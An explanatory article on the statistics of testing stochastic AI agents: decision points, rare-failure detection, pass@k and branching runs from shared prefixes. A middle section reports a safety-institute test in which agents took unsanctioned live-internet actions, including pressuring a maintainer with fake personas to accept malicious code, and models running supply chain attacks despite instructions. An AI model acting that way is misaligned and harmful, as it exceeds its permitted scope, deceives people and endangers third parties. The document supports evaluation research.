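# Allocating evaluation effort across decision points in tests of stochastic AI agents

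## What is a decision point, and what does a repeated agent test sample?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as database queries or a code terminal, and to a program that runs it through a task in several steps. At each step the model produces text, the program turns that text into an action, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and research. An agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers give it each task several times. They need to allocate these attempts carefully, because each one costs money and the worst failures may occur only in situations that few attempts reach.

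### What a test consists of

A scenario is a task specification that testers can run any number of times. It consists of a starting state, a goal, rules and a success check. A run is one complete execution of the agent on a scenario. Anthropic calls a scenario a "task" and a run a "trial", and research papers often call a run a "rollout" or "trajectory".

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such scenarios, 115 about retail orders and 50 about airline reservations. The agent receives a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never receives, so the agent has to get the facts through conversation. In one retail scenario, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If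 she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The simulated user has no access to the agent's tool calls, and it ends the run by sending a stop signal.

A program then checks whether the final database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts that the customer needed (here two sums, 54.04 and 41.64). A run that misses either condition counts as a failure. This check is inexpensive and objective, and it works however the conversation goes, but its result can be wrong, so a failure rate is only the rate of failing that particular check. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. An agent that falsely promised a refund and never issued it could also pass, as long as the database and the required facts were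 right. Conversely, Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

### Where chance enters

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the sources of variation by layer, starting with the text itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a routine called the decoder usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In their toy example, a customer-service agent choosing its next action has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating to a human, a 14% chance of asking a clarifying question and a 2% chance of denying the request. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw can replace a lookup with a refusal and change everything after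 it.

A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The denial has a 2% probability at temperature 1, about 0.1% at 0.5, and about 8% at 2. The model's underlying scores are the same in all three cases. Temperature matters for studying rare failures because a change that barely alters the probability of the most common action can make the rarest one many times more or less likely.

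The simulated user is also a language model, so its replies vary in the same way. Tools can add variation too, but in τ-bench the same action on the same database always gives the same result, so the differences between runs come from the two language models. Outside such a controlled test, web pages change, databases update and calls time out. Testers can often make token sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, but Hydari and Iqbal note that this does not stop a live web page from changing.

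The last and least obvious source is the serving hardware. Identical inputs often give different outputs even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round at each addition, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the decoder picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that batch size affects reproducibility, and that spreading a model over more processors may make its output less stable.

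These effects are large enough to change test results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Even at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate random draw, one agent solved 19.8% of the issues in its worst pass through the benchmark and 25.2% in its best, out of ten passes with identical settings.

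### The tree of runs

All the possible runs of a scenario form a tree whose root is the starting state. At each fork, the agent writes a message or calls a tool, the tool returns a result, or the simulated user replies. A path from the root to a tip is one run, and every tip is either a pass or a failure. The whole tree is too large to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a stretch of only 20 tokens has about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible forms. A repeated test draws a handful of paths, each with a probability equal to the product of the probabilities at its forks.

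A prefix, written $h$, is everything that has happened in a run up to a given step, including any changes the agent has made to the database. A continuation is the rest of the run after a prefix. Branching means starting several continuations from one prefix, usually by using a stored copy of the conversation, the agent's memory and the database.

Two probabilities describe failure on this tree. The overall failure rate, $p$, is the chance that a run started from the beginning ends in failure. The prefix failure probability, $q(h)$, is the chance that the agent fails if it continues from prefix $h$. At the root, $q$ equals $p$. At the end of a finished run, $q$ is either 0 or 1, because the verdict is in. Everywhere between, the value at a prefix is the average of the values one step later:

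$$q(h) = \sum_x P(x \mid h)\, q(hx)$$

Here $x$ runs over everything that could happen next, $P(x \mid h)$ is the chance that it does, and $hx$ is the prefix with $x$ added. If one starts at the root and applies this rule step after step, the result is

$$p = \sum_{h \in C} P(h)\, q(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the chance that a run reaches $h$, and $C$ is any set of prefixes such that every run passes through exactly one of them. The set could hold, for example, all prefixes that end with the customer's third message, together with any runs that finish earlier. So $p$ is the average of $q(h)$ over the prefixes that the agent reaches, and each prefix counts in proportion to how often the agent reaches it.

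A decision point is a prefix at which the next action or message substantially changes the chance of failure, meaning that $q(hx)$ differs widely from one $x$ to another. This is a matter of degree, since "substantially" has no agreed threshold. A greeting is rarely a decision point, because the run is about as likely to fail after one polite opening as after another. A high $q(h)$ is not enough to make a prefix a decision point. Once the agent has issued a wrong refund that it cannot reverse, $q(h)$ is 1 whatever happens next, so a tester would learn nothing from further continuations.

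Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, build a test method on this picture. They observe that many customer-service conversations share long beginnings and then diverge at a few critical points, which they call junctions. A junction is the customer's turn at which a different message would most change what the agent does afterwards. It is similar to a decision point but not identical, because a message can greatly change the agent's behaviour (by sending it to another tool, say) without changing the chance of failure.

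### An airline refund

Changing a single message can change whether an agent follows policy, as in one case that Nakash and colleagues recorded. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation, and the airline's records showed no insurance. In the original run, the customer had no verifiable proof of insurance, and the agent followed the policy by escalating the case without cancelling. The researchers then returned to that point in the conversation and substituted a message in which the customer supplied an insurance confirmation number. This time the agent cancelled the reservation, although the record still showed no insurance.

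A single pair of runs says nothing about how often such a thing happens. The following example borrows the situation and adds invented numbers. Suppose that an airline agent reaches, in 2% of runs, a customer who claims insurance that the records do not show. In that state it wrongly refunds 10% of the time, and it never fails anywhere else. Then

$$p = 0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.002$$

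or 0.2%. Out of 10,000 runs, about 200 would reach the false claim and about 20 would end in a wrong refund.

"The customer claims insurance" describes many prefixes, because a customer can word the claim in many ways, and the 10% is an average over them. The example also contains two decision points in a row. Just before the customer gives a reason for the refund, $q$ is 0.2%, and the customer's message moves it to either 10% or zero. If it moves to 10%, the agent's response then moves it to either 100% or zero. Counting only the agent's choices as decision points would miss the first one, which is where the failure's rarity comes from.

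The 10% in this product depends mostly on the agent, while the 2% depends mostly on the simulated user. If a model played a pushier customer and made the false claim in 10% of runs, $p$ would rise to 1% with no change in the agent. Testers can check this kind of dependence directly by replacing only the simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) chose τ-bench partly because human users can take that role while the agent and the success check stay identical. A value of $p$ therefore depends on the whole combination of agent, temperature, tools and simulated user, and it carries over to real customers only as far as the simulated ones resemble them.

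### Finding failures and measuring them

Testers run agents repeatedly for two purposes, discovery and estimation. Discovery means finding failures, regardless of how often they occur, and it produces transcripts that a developer can read to fix the failures. Estimation means measuring how often failures occur in the tested distribution of runs, and it produces a failure rate with a margin of error.

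The same data can be useful for discovering failures but misleading as an estimate of how often they occur. If a tester starts 1,000 continuations from the false insurance claim, about 100 of them should end in a wrong refund. That is an excellent result for discovery, but the 10% rate is $q(h)$ at that state, which is fifty times the overall failure rate $p$ of 0.2%. The tester can get $p$ from $q(h)$ only by multiplying it by the 2% of runs that reach the state. Nakash and colleagues report failed runs per 100,000 tokens of agent output and the number of scenarios with at least one failure. Both are sensible measures of discovery, but neither is an estimate of $p$.

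How to allocate runs also depends on the purpose of the test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, cite earlier work in which testing more scenarios with fewer runs each can give the most precise estimate of average accuracy under a fixed budget. They argue that discovering failures instead calls for concentrating runs where failures seem likely.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also separate how often a scenario fails from how much the failure matters. The usual statistics count a failed lookup and a wrongly executed payment as one failure each. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury instead give every scenario a fixed severity score before any run: 5 if it calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it calls for a change to the records with a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only has to read information. The principle is sound, but the score is based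 on the scenario's instruction and its list of correct actions, so it may understate the harm of a wrong action. In the insurance example, the correct action is to refuse, so the list might contain no payment or cancellation, and the scenario could receive a low score even though its characteristic failure is a wrongly paid refund.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury pose the allocation problem for scenarios. Given a fixed number of runs and a collection of scenarios with unknown failure rates, the tester must choose which scenarios to run and which to repeat, aiming to maximise the total severity of the failures found. Branching adds another choice, so the tester can now add scenarios, run existing ones again from the start, or continue from chosen prefixes. New scenarios test situations that existing ones don't contain, but they are laborious to write because the tools, policy, database entries and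 correct outcome all have to agree. A fresh run generates the whole conversation and reaches each part of the tree at its natural frequency. A continuation avoids regenerating the beginning but tests only what can follow the chosen prefix.

In the airline example, 1,000 fresh runs would reach the false claim about 20 times and produce about two wrong refunds. The 1,000 continuations produce about 100 wrong refunds and cost less per attempt, but they don't show how often customers make the claim or what happens in any other part of the tree. They also require the tester to already have the right prefix. Only about one fresh run in fifty reaches it, and the agent then handles the claim correctly nine times out of ten, in which case the automatic check records the same pass as for a run in which insurance never came up.

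## How many full runs does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose that a tester runs one scenario $n$ times from the start, and that each run fails with the same probability $p$ however the others turn out. One run passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In the airline example $p$ is 0.2%. Ten runs then have a 2% chance of showing a wrong refund, 100 runs have an 18% chance, and 1,000 runs have an 86% chance. To find how many runs give a chosen chance $c$, one solves the formula for $n$:

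$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund requires 1,497 runs. The first one appears after $1/p$, or 500, runs on average, but a tester who stops at 500 has a 37% chance of seeing none. When $p$ is small, a 95% chance requires about $3/p$ runs, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs.

### What a clean record rules out

A tester normally doesn't know $p$ and has only the results. If all $n$ runs passed, the same formula shows which failure rates would make that result surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5% or less, the largest rate still compatible with a clean record satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

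$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the tester can put the failure rate below about 1%, and it takes 1,500 clean runs to put it below 0.2%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. Five clean runs give a bound of 45% by the exact formula, where $3/n$ would give 60%.

The 5% describes how often the method goes wrong. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on how plausible the tester found high and low rates before the test.

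Finding a rare failure takes far fewer runs than estimating its rate precisely. If 1,000 airline runs produced two wrong refunds, the tester would have two transcripts to learn from and an estimated rate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 100 failures, or about 50,000 runs at that rate. For rates this low, testers use methods that sample failures more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

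### Going through the false claim

In nearly all of the 1,497 runs, the false insurance claim never comes up. It comes up in 2% of runs, so 149 full runs are enough for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. If the tester saves that state and starts continuations from it, each has a 10% chance of a wrong refund, so 29 continuations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Both stages have to succeed, so 149 full runs followed by 29 continuations give a combined chance of about 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 182 full runs and 35 continuations. That totals about 217 attempts, compared with 1,497 using full runs alone, and the continuations are shorter than full runs.

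The comparison holds only if the tester recognises the state. Of the 182 full runs, three or four will contain the false claim. The agent will probably have handled it correctly each time, and the automatic check will have recorded a pass. So the tester has to suspect that an unsupported insurance claim is dangerous before it has caused any failure, and then find it among the passing transcripts. If a search finds only half of the claims, the number of full runs needed roughly doubles. If nobody looks, the tester has no state to branch from and again needs 1,497 full runs.

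The saved state also has to be typical, because all continuations of one prefix share its wording and history. The 1,497 full runs could also have revealed failures elsewhere that the tester had not thought of.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics are common in reports of repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask for several solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench because in tasks such as airline refunds, the company cannot run the agent several times and give the customer the best decision.

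For one scenario with failure rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-p^k$ and pass^k equals $(1-p)^k$. In practice a tester performs $m$ runs of each of $N$ scenarios and counts the successes $s_i$ and the failures $f_i$ in scenario $i$. The estimates that Bjarnason and colleagues use then amount to

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \binom{f_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \binom{s_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

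The binomial coefficients count selections of $k$ runs. If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs and $k$ is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs. Every selection contains at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 56 selections contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%.

Neither pass@k nor pass^k can measure a rare, severe failure. For the airline scenario, pass@8 is indistinguishable from 100%, because one good run in eight is enough. The true pass^8 is 98.4%, and one minus pass^k is the detection formula, so a tester who performs eight runs will see eight passes 98.4% of the time and report a pass^8 of 100%. Choosing a larger $k$ doesn't help unless the tester also performs more runs, since $k$ cannot exceed the number of runs, $m$. Averaging across a set of 50 scenarios shrinks the 1.6-point shortfall to 0.03 points if the other 49 never fail.

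Both statistics also leave out severity, because they are calculated from a single verdict per run. If an agent completes its task but does something harmful along the way, the run may count as a success.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much ordinary verdicts vary between repetitions in a study of 60,000 runs. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two surrounding programs, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and ran every pair both at temperature 0 and at its recommended temperature. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests to check whether the agent's code change works.

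Each configuration's best and worst passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points between two agents, each measured once, can therefore be due to chance alone. The typical standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. The researchers calculate that, with this much variation, a tester needs 9 passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 passes for a difference of 1 point.

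Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six pairs of model and program, and for four the standard deviation was higher. Ten passes are too few to show that temperature 0 makes results less stable, but nothing here suggests that it helps. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent also solved only 20.4% of the issues at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore test a noticeably different agent from the one people will use, and still not get repeatable results.

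The study's pass@k figures show that this luck affects some issues more than others. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the issues in an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some issues almost every time and others almost never, so repeated runs disagree mainly on the issues in between.

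The researchers compared pairs of runs on the same issue token by token to find where they separated. The first difference usually came within about the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 delayed the median first difference from the 5th token to the 56th, but runs still diverged.

Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on a task to make Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, work with Python's ordinary iteration. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In the first run, the model then searched inside a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right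 place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a small difference cascading into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't separate the effect of the 94th token from the effects of later randomness. Showing that the token was a decision point would require running many continuations from each wording and comparing their failure rates. The position of the first difference doesn't show this either, because the analysis covers all pairs that diverged, including those with the same verdict.

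Even this study is small for detecting rare failures. Its 60,000 runs include only ten per issue for each configuration. If an agent had a 0.2% chance of taking a disastrous action on one issue, there would be a 98% chance that none of its ten runs showed it, and ten clean runs don't rule out rates of up to 26%. The large number of runs helps more with a failure that can happen on any issue. If its average rate were 0.2%, the 5,000 runs of one configuration would contain about ten examples.

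### Consistency scores

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability across a wider range of models, 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of general-assistant problems that require web browsing and file handling, and from τ-bench's airline scenarios. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline scenarios because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Excluding faulty scenarios is important when looking for rare failures, because a wrong answer key can easily cause more recorded failures than the agent's own mistakes do.

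In Princeton University's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent's consistency score for a task is $(2\hat{s}-1)^2$, where $\hat{s}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Out of five runs, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Averaged over tasks, the agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

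So these agents vary considerably on tasks they sometimes solve, and greater accuracy has not removed the variation. But we can learn little about rare failures from this, because the airline agent would pass all five runs 99% of the time and receive a perfect score of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are "a tail phenomenon". An average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. To check safety, they have a language model read the complete transcript and look for broken rules, such as a wrong charge or a skipped identity check. This can catch violations that the final verdict misses. Wrong amounts of money were the most common violation, and the newest models had fewer violations overall.

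Their separate safety score is still an average. They multiply the probability of a violation by its mean severity and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and the worst kind has a severity of 1. An agent that commits the worst kind in 0.2% of runs therefore scores 0.998, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 0.8% of runs. Readers concerned with rare, severe violations need the counts at each level of severity, which the researchers also report.

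Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted by the same group to the US standards agency NIST, gives a practical reason to look at results scenario by scenario. Two agents can have the same accuracy while one fails a fixed set of tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Suppose both pass 90% of runs. If the first always fails the same tenth of the tasks, one run of each task is enough to find them all. If the second has a 10% chance of failing each task, one run of each misses most of the tasks it can fail, and its pass^5 is 59%, against 90% for the first agent. The airline refund scenario is an extreme case of the second kind and looks solved because it nearly always passes.

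### Are the failures independent?

The detection formula and the $3/n$ bound hold only if the runs are independent and share the same failure rate. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report systematic violations of independence, but they tested independence between errors at different steps within a run, not between separate runs. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two surrounding programs, for 23,392 completed runs in total. With the simpler program, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

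If every step failed independently at a constant rate, success on a task four times as long would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For the model Qwen3 30B, this predicts a success rate of about 33%, but the researchers observed 22%. They conclude that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong.

If two steps each go wrong 10% of the time, 81% of runs are free of error when the errors are independent, and 90% are when the errors always occur together. Correlation by itself therefore makes clean runs more common, so a decline faster than independence predicts doesn't show that errors are correlated. It more likely means that the individual steps of long tasks are harder. Not every model declines faster than predicted. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the short tasks, which predicts about 74% on tasks four times as long, but it passed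 84.8% of them.

To keep runs independent, Khanal and colleagues started each one in a fresh copy of its files. In a trial of the set-up, however, three models on free accounts hit a daily usage limit after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. A tester who applies the $3/n$ bound should count only completed runs in $n$ and check that the missing ones were not the hard ones.

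In a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs did affect one another. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempted a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks in July 2026. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used accounts in the names of several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

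The overall rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) pools seven models and is not the failure rate of any one of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. Nine clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 28%, even if the runs are independent.

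These runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces the 19 actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Conditions also differed between runs, because faulty instructions in some implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The test shows that serious events can be concentrated in a few runs, but AISI says it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

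The discovery came from AISI's security monitoring, not from the challenge's success check. The monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff went through all the runs only after that alert. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, there might have been no alert.

The rate also depends heavily on the model and the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a later AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one attack takes 9 independent runs at Astra's rate and 47 at Sol's.

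The starting point can matter just as much. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the journalist Kumari describes how Anthropic later replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In the original test, only 9 of Mythos 5's 43 full runs contained an unsanctioned action of any kind. Anthropic could choose that point because the attack was already on record, but a tester looking for a failure nobody has seen yet has no such transcript to start from.

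## What happens when many runs share the same beginning?

When a tester runs a scenario from the start many times, each run generates its own opening, but the openings are similar because the customer's goal, the policy and the tools are the same. These runs use up the budget on routine steps. If the tester instead continues each run from the same saved state, the openings are identical, and the results depend on which opening the tester saved.

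### Similar openings in different words

Two fresh runs rarely match word for word for long. Nakash and colleagues measured how much of a τ-bench run matches other runs token for token before the first difference, and found 0.59% in airline scenarios, 0.51% in retail and 0.54% in telecom. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar results with coding agents, including one whose median first difference came 0.5% of the way through the run.

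These figures are compatible with the observation that customer-service conversations share long beginnings, because the count stops at the first different token, even if the agent has only written "Sure" instead of "Of course". In an airline scenario, the agent will usually ask who the customer is, look up the reservation and ask for a reason, though the wording varies. The tools return the same result for the same action, so two runs that have made the same lookups contain nearly the same facts. $q(h)$ is therefore probably about the same for both, even though their prefixes differ in wording.

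The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Nakash and colleagues describe the openings as similar in meaning, but they measured exact overlap. A small difference in wording can also come just before a large difference in behaviour, as in the two Django runs that separated at the 94th token.

A server can reuse stored intermediate calculations for a stretch of text only when the tokens match exactly, so fresh runs have to recompute their routine steps every time. An average airline run in the same study used about 5,760 tokens, counting both the agent and the simulated user. At that length, the 1,497 full runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the wrong refund would use about 8.6 million tokens.

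Fresh runs are useful for estimation because they directly measure how often the claim comes up. But if the goal is discovery, the tester learns almost nothing from the thousandth ordinary cancellation.

### Runs that end early

A run gives no information about what would have happened if it had continued. In the insurance case that Nakash and colleagues recorded, the original run ended when the agent escalated to a human, so it didn't show how the agent would respond to a confirmation number, which is where the failure was.

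Suppose an agent gets 5% of payments wrong, but 60% of its runs end with a transfer to a human before any payment. Then 2% of full runs will contain a payment error. If a developer changes the agent so that it transfers only 10% of customers, the rate rises to 4.5%, although the agent handles payments no worse than before. The 2% was a correct overall failure rate for the earlier agent, but a poor measure of how safely it handled payments. Early failures hide later ones in the same way. A coding agent that breaks a file in its third step may never reach deployment, so repairing the first fault can reveal a second.

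Step limits also end runs early. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and measured how often they still succeeded within what remained of a 100-step limit. With their main agent, 31% of the 15,576 continuations ran out of steps and were counted as failures. With a weaker agent, the share was 58%. When the researchers gave ten of the weaker agent's restarted runs the full 100 steps at every point, the largest drop in its chance of success came later in all ten, so some tasks had looked lost only because the agent had too few steps left.

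The effect reverses when the check looks for forbidden actions. If an agent would have deleted a customer's data at step 110, a run that stops at step 100 passes the check.

### One prefix, many continuations

In the branched runs of Nakash and colleagues, the exact shared prefix made up 35% of the tokens in airline scenarios, 43% in retail and 58% in telecom. Every continuation of a prefix keeps the same customer wording and the same agent lookups up to the branch point. If the tester then lets the agent and the simulated user continue as usual, the share of continuations that fail estimates $q(h)$ for that one prefix.

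Running many continuations from the same prefix can give a very precise estimate of the rate from that prefix. Continuations are independent once the prefix is fixed, so averaging over $k$ of them divides the variance by $k$, as *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) sets out in its analysis of agent training. In the airline example, 1,000 continuations from the false claim give a rate of about 10%, with a 95% margin of about two percentage points either way. More continuations would narrow that margin but would not bring the result closer to the overall rate of 0.2%.

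Adding fresh runs to the pool still gives the wrong failure rate. With 1,000 fresh runs and 1,000 continuations, the tester expects 102 failures in 2,000 attempts, or 5.1%, but that figure depends on how many attempts of each kind the tester ran. The pooled rate can also be too low. If all 1,000 continuations start from customers with an ordinary reason for cancelling, only the fresh runs can produce failures, and the expected pooled rate is 0.1%, half the true rate. Weighting the attempts can correct the pooled rate if the tester knows how often each prefix occurs.

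A simpler remedy is to choose the prefixes at random. The tester performs some fresh runs, cuts each one at a point fixed in advance, such as the customer's third message, and starts the same number of continuations from each cut. Dangerous prefixes then appear in proportion to how often the agent reaches them, so the plain average over all continuations is unbiased. It is still less precise than an average over the same number of independent runs.

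### How many independent runs the continuations are worth

Let $H$ be a randomly chosen prefix, and let $Y$ be 1 if a continuation from it fails and 0 if it passes. Before anyone knows which prefix comes up, $Y$ has the same variance as a fresh run, $p(1-p)$. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[q(H)]}_{\text{between prefixes}} + \underbrace{E\big[q(H)\,(1-q(H))\big]}_{\text{within prefixes}}$$

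The between-prefix part, $B$, arises because some prefixes are more dangerous than others, and the within-prefix part, $W$, comes from the randomness that remains after the prefix.

Now take $k$ random prefixes with $m$ continuations each, for a total of $n = km$. Averaging over the continuations of one prefix reduces $W$ to $W/m$ but leaves $B$ as it was, because all $m$ share the same prefix. Averaging over the $k$ prefixes then divides both parts by $k$:

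$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{B}{k} + \frac{W}{km}$$

The correlation between two continuations of the same prefix is $r = B/(B+W)$. Substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big]$$

With $n$ independent runs the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. The continuations are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent runs.

In the airline example, with the cut just after the customer gives a reason, $q(H)$ is 10% with probability 0.02 and otherwise zero. So $B = 0.02 \times 0.10^2 - 0.002^2 = 0.000196$, $W = 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.0018$, and the correlation $r$ is about 0.098. If one continuation fails, another from the same prefix fails with probability $p + r(1-p)$, which is 10% here, compared with an overall failure rate of 0.2%.

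The table shows 100 continuations divided in different ways.

| Prefixes × continuations | Worth in independent runs | Chance that no prefix contains the false claim | Chance of at least one wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 50 × 2 | 91 | 36% | 17% |
| 10 × 10 | 53 | 82% | 12% |
| 1 × 100 | 9 | 98% | 2% |

The expected number of wrong refunds is 0.2 in every row. With fewer prefixes, the wrong refunds are more clustered, so most tests find none and a few find several. The figure of 53 is too reassuring in one respect, because it describes precision averaged over many repetitions of the test. In 82% of tests with ten prefixes, the dangerous state never appears, and a tester cannot tell this from the results.

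Each further continuation from the same ten prefixes adds less information. As $m$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $k/r$, so continuations from these ten prefixes can never be worth more than about 102 independent runs. Uneven allocation lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ further. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training search agents on branched runs, gives a version of the formula for unequal groups. It replaces $m$ with $\sum m_c^2/n$, where $m_c$ is the number of continuations from prefix $c$. If one prefix gets 55 of the 100 continuations and the other nine get five each, the 100 runs are worth 24 independent runs instead of 53. This calculation assumes that the tester fixed the numbers beforehand and did not add continuations wherever failures appeared.

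The value of $r$ depends on where the shared prefix ends. In the airline example, it is zero before the customer gives a reason, 0.098 just after, and 1 once the agent has decided about the refund. Fu and colleagues also found higher correlations with longer shared prefixes in 512 trees of runs by an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The correlation between runs with a shared prefix was 0.385 at the first level of the tree and 0.594 at the fourth, although the confidence intervals overlap. With ten continuations from each of ten prefixes, these correlations would make 100 continuations equivalent to about 22 and 16 independent runs, respectively. Fu and colleagues do not calculate an effective number of runs because their method chose the branching points adaptively, so the simple formula may not hold.

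*EPIG-Tree* (2026), which is also about training, applies the law of total variance at a fixed prefix to separate the variance due to the choice of the next action from the variance due to everything after that action. The part due to the next action is large exactly when $q(hx)$ differs widely between actions, so it can be used to measure how much of a decision point the prefix is.

### Checks on the formula

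*The Critical Horizon* (2026) tested the formula for a single shared beginning, where $k$ is 1 and the ceiling is $1/r$. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.15, 256 runs reduced the variance as much as 6.6 independent ones would, just below the ceiling of 6.7. In another test, a language model answered school mathematics problems 16 times each. The correlation was about 0.49, and the 16 answers were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

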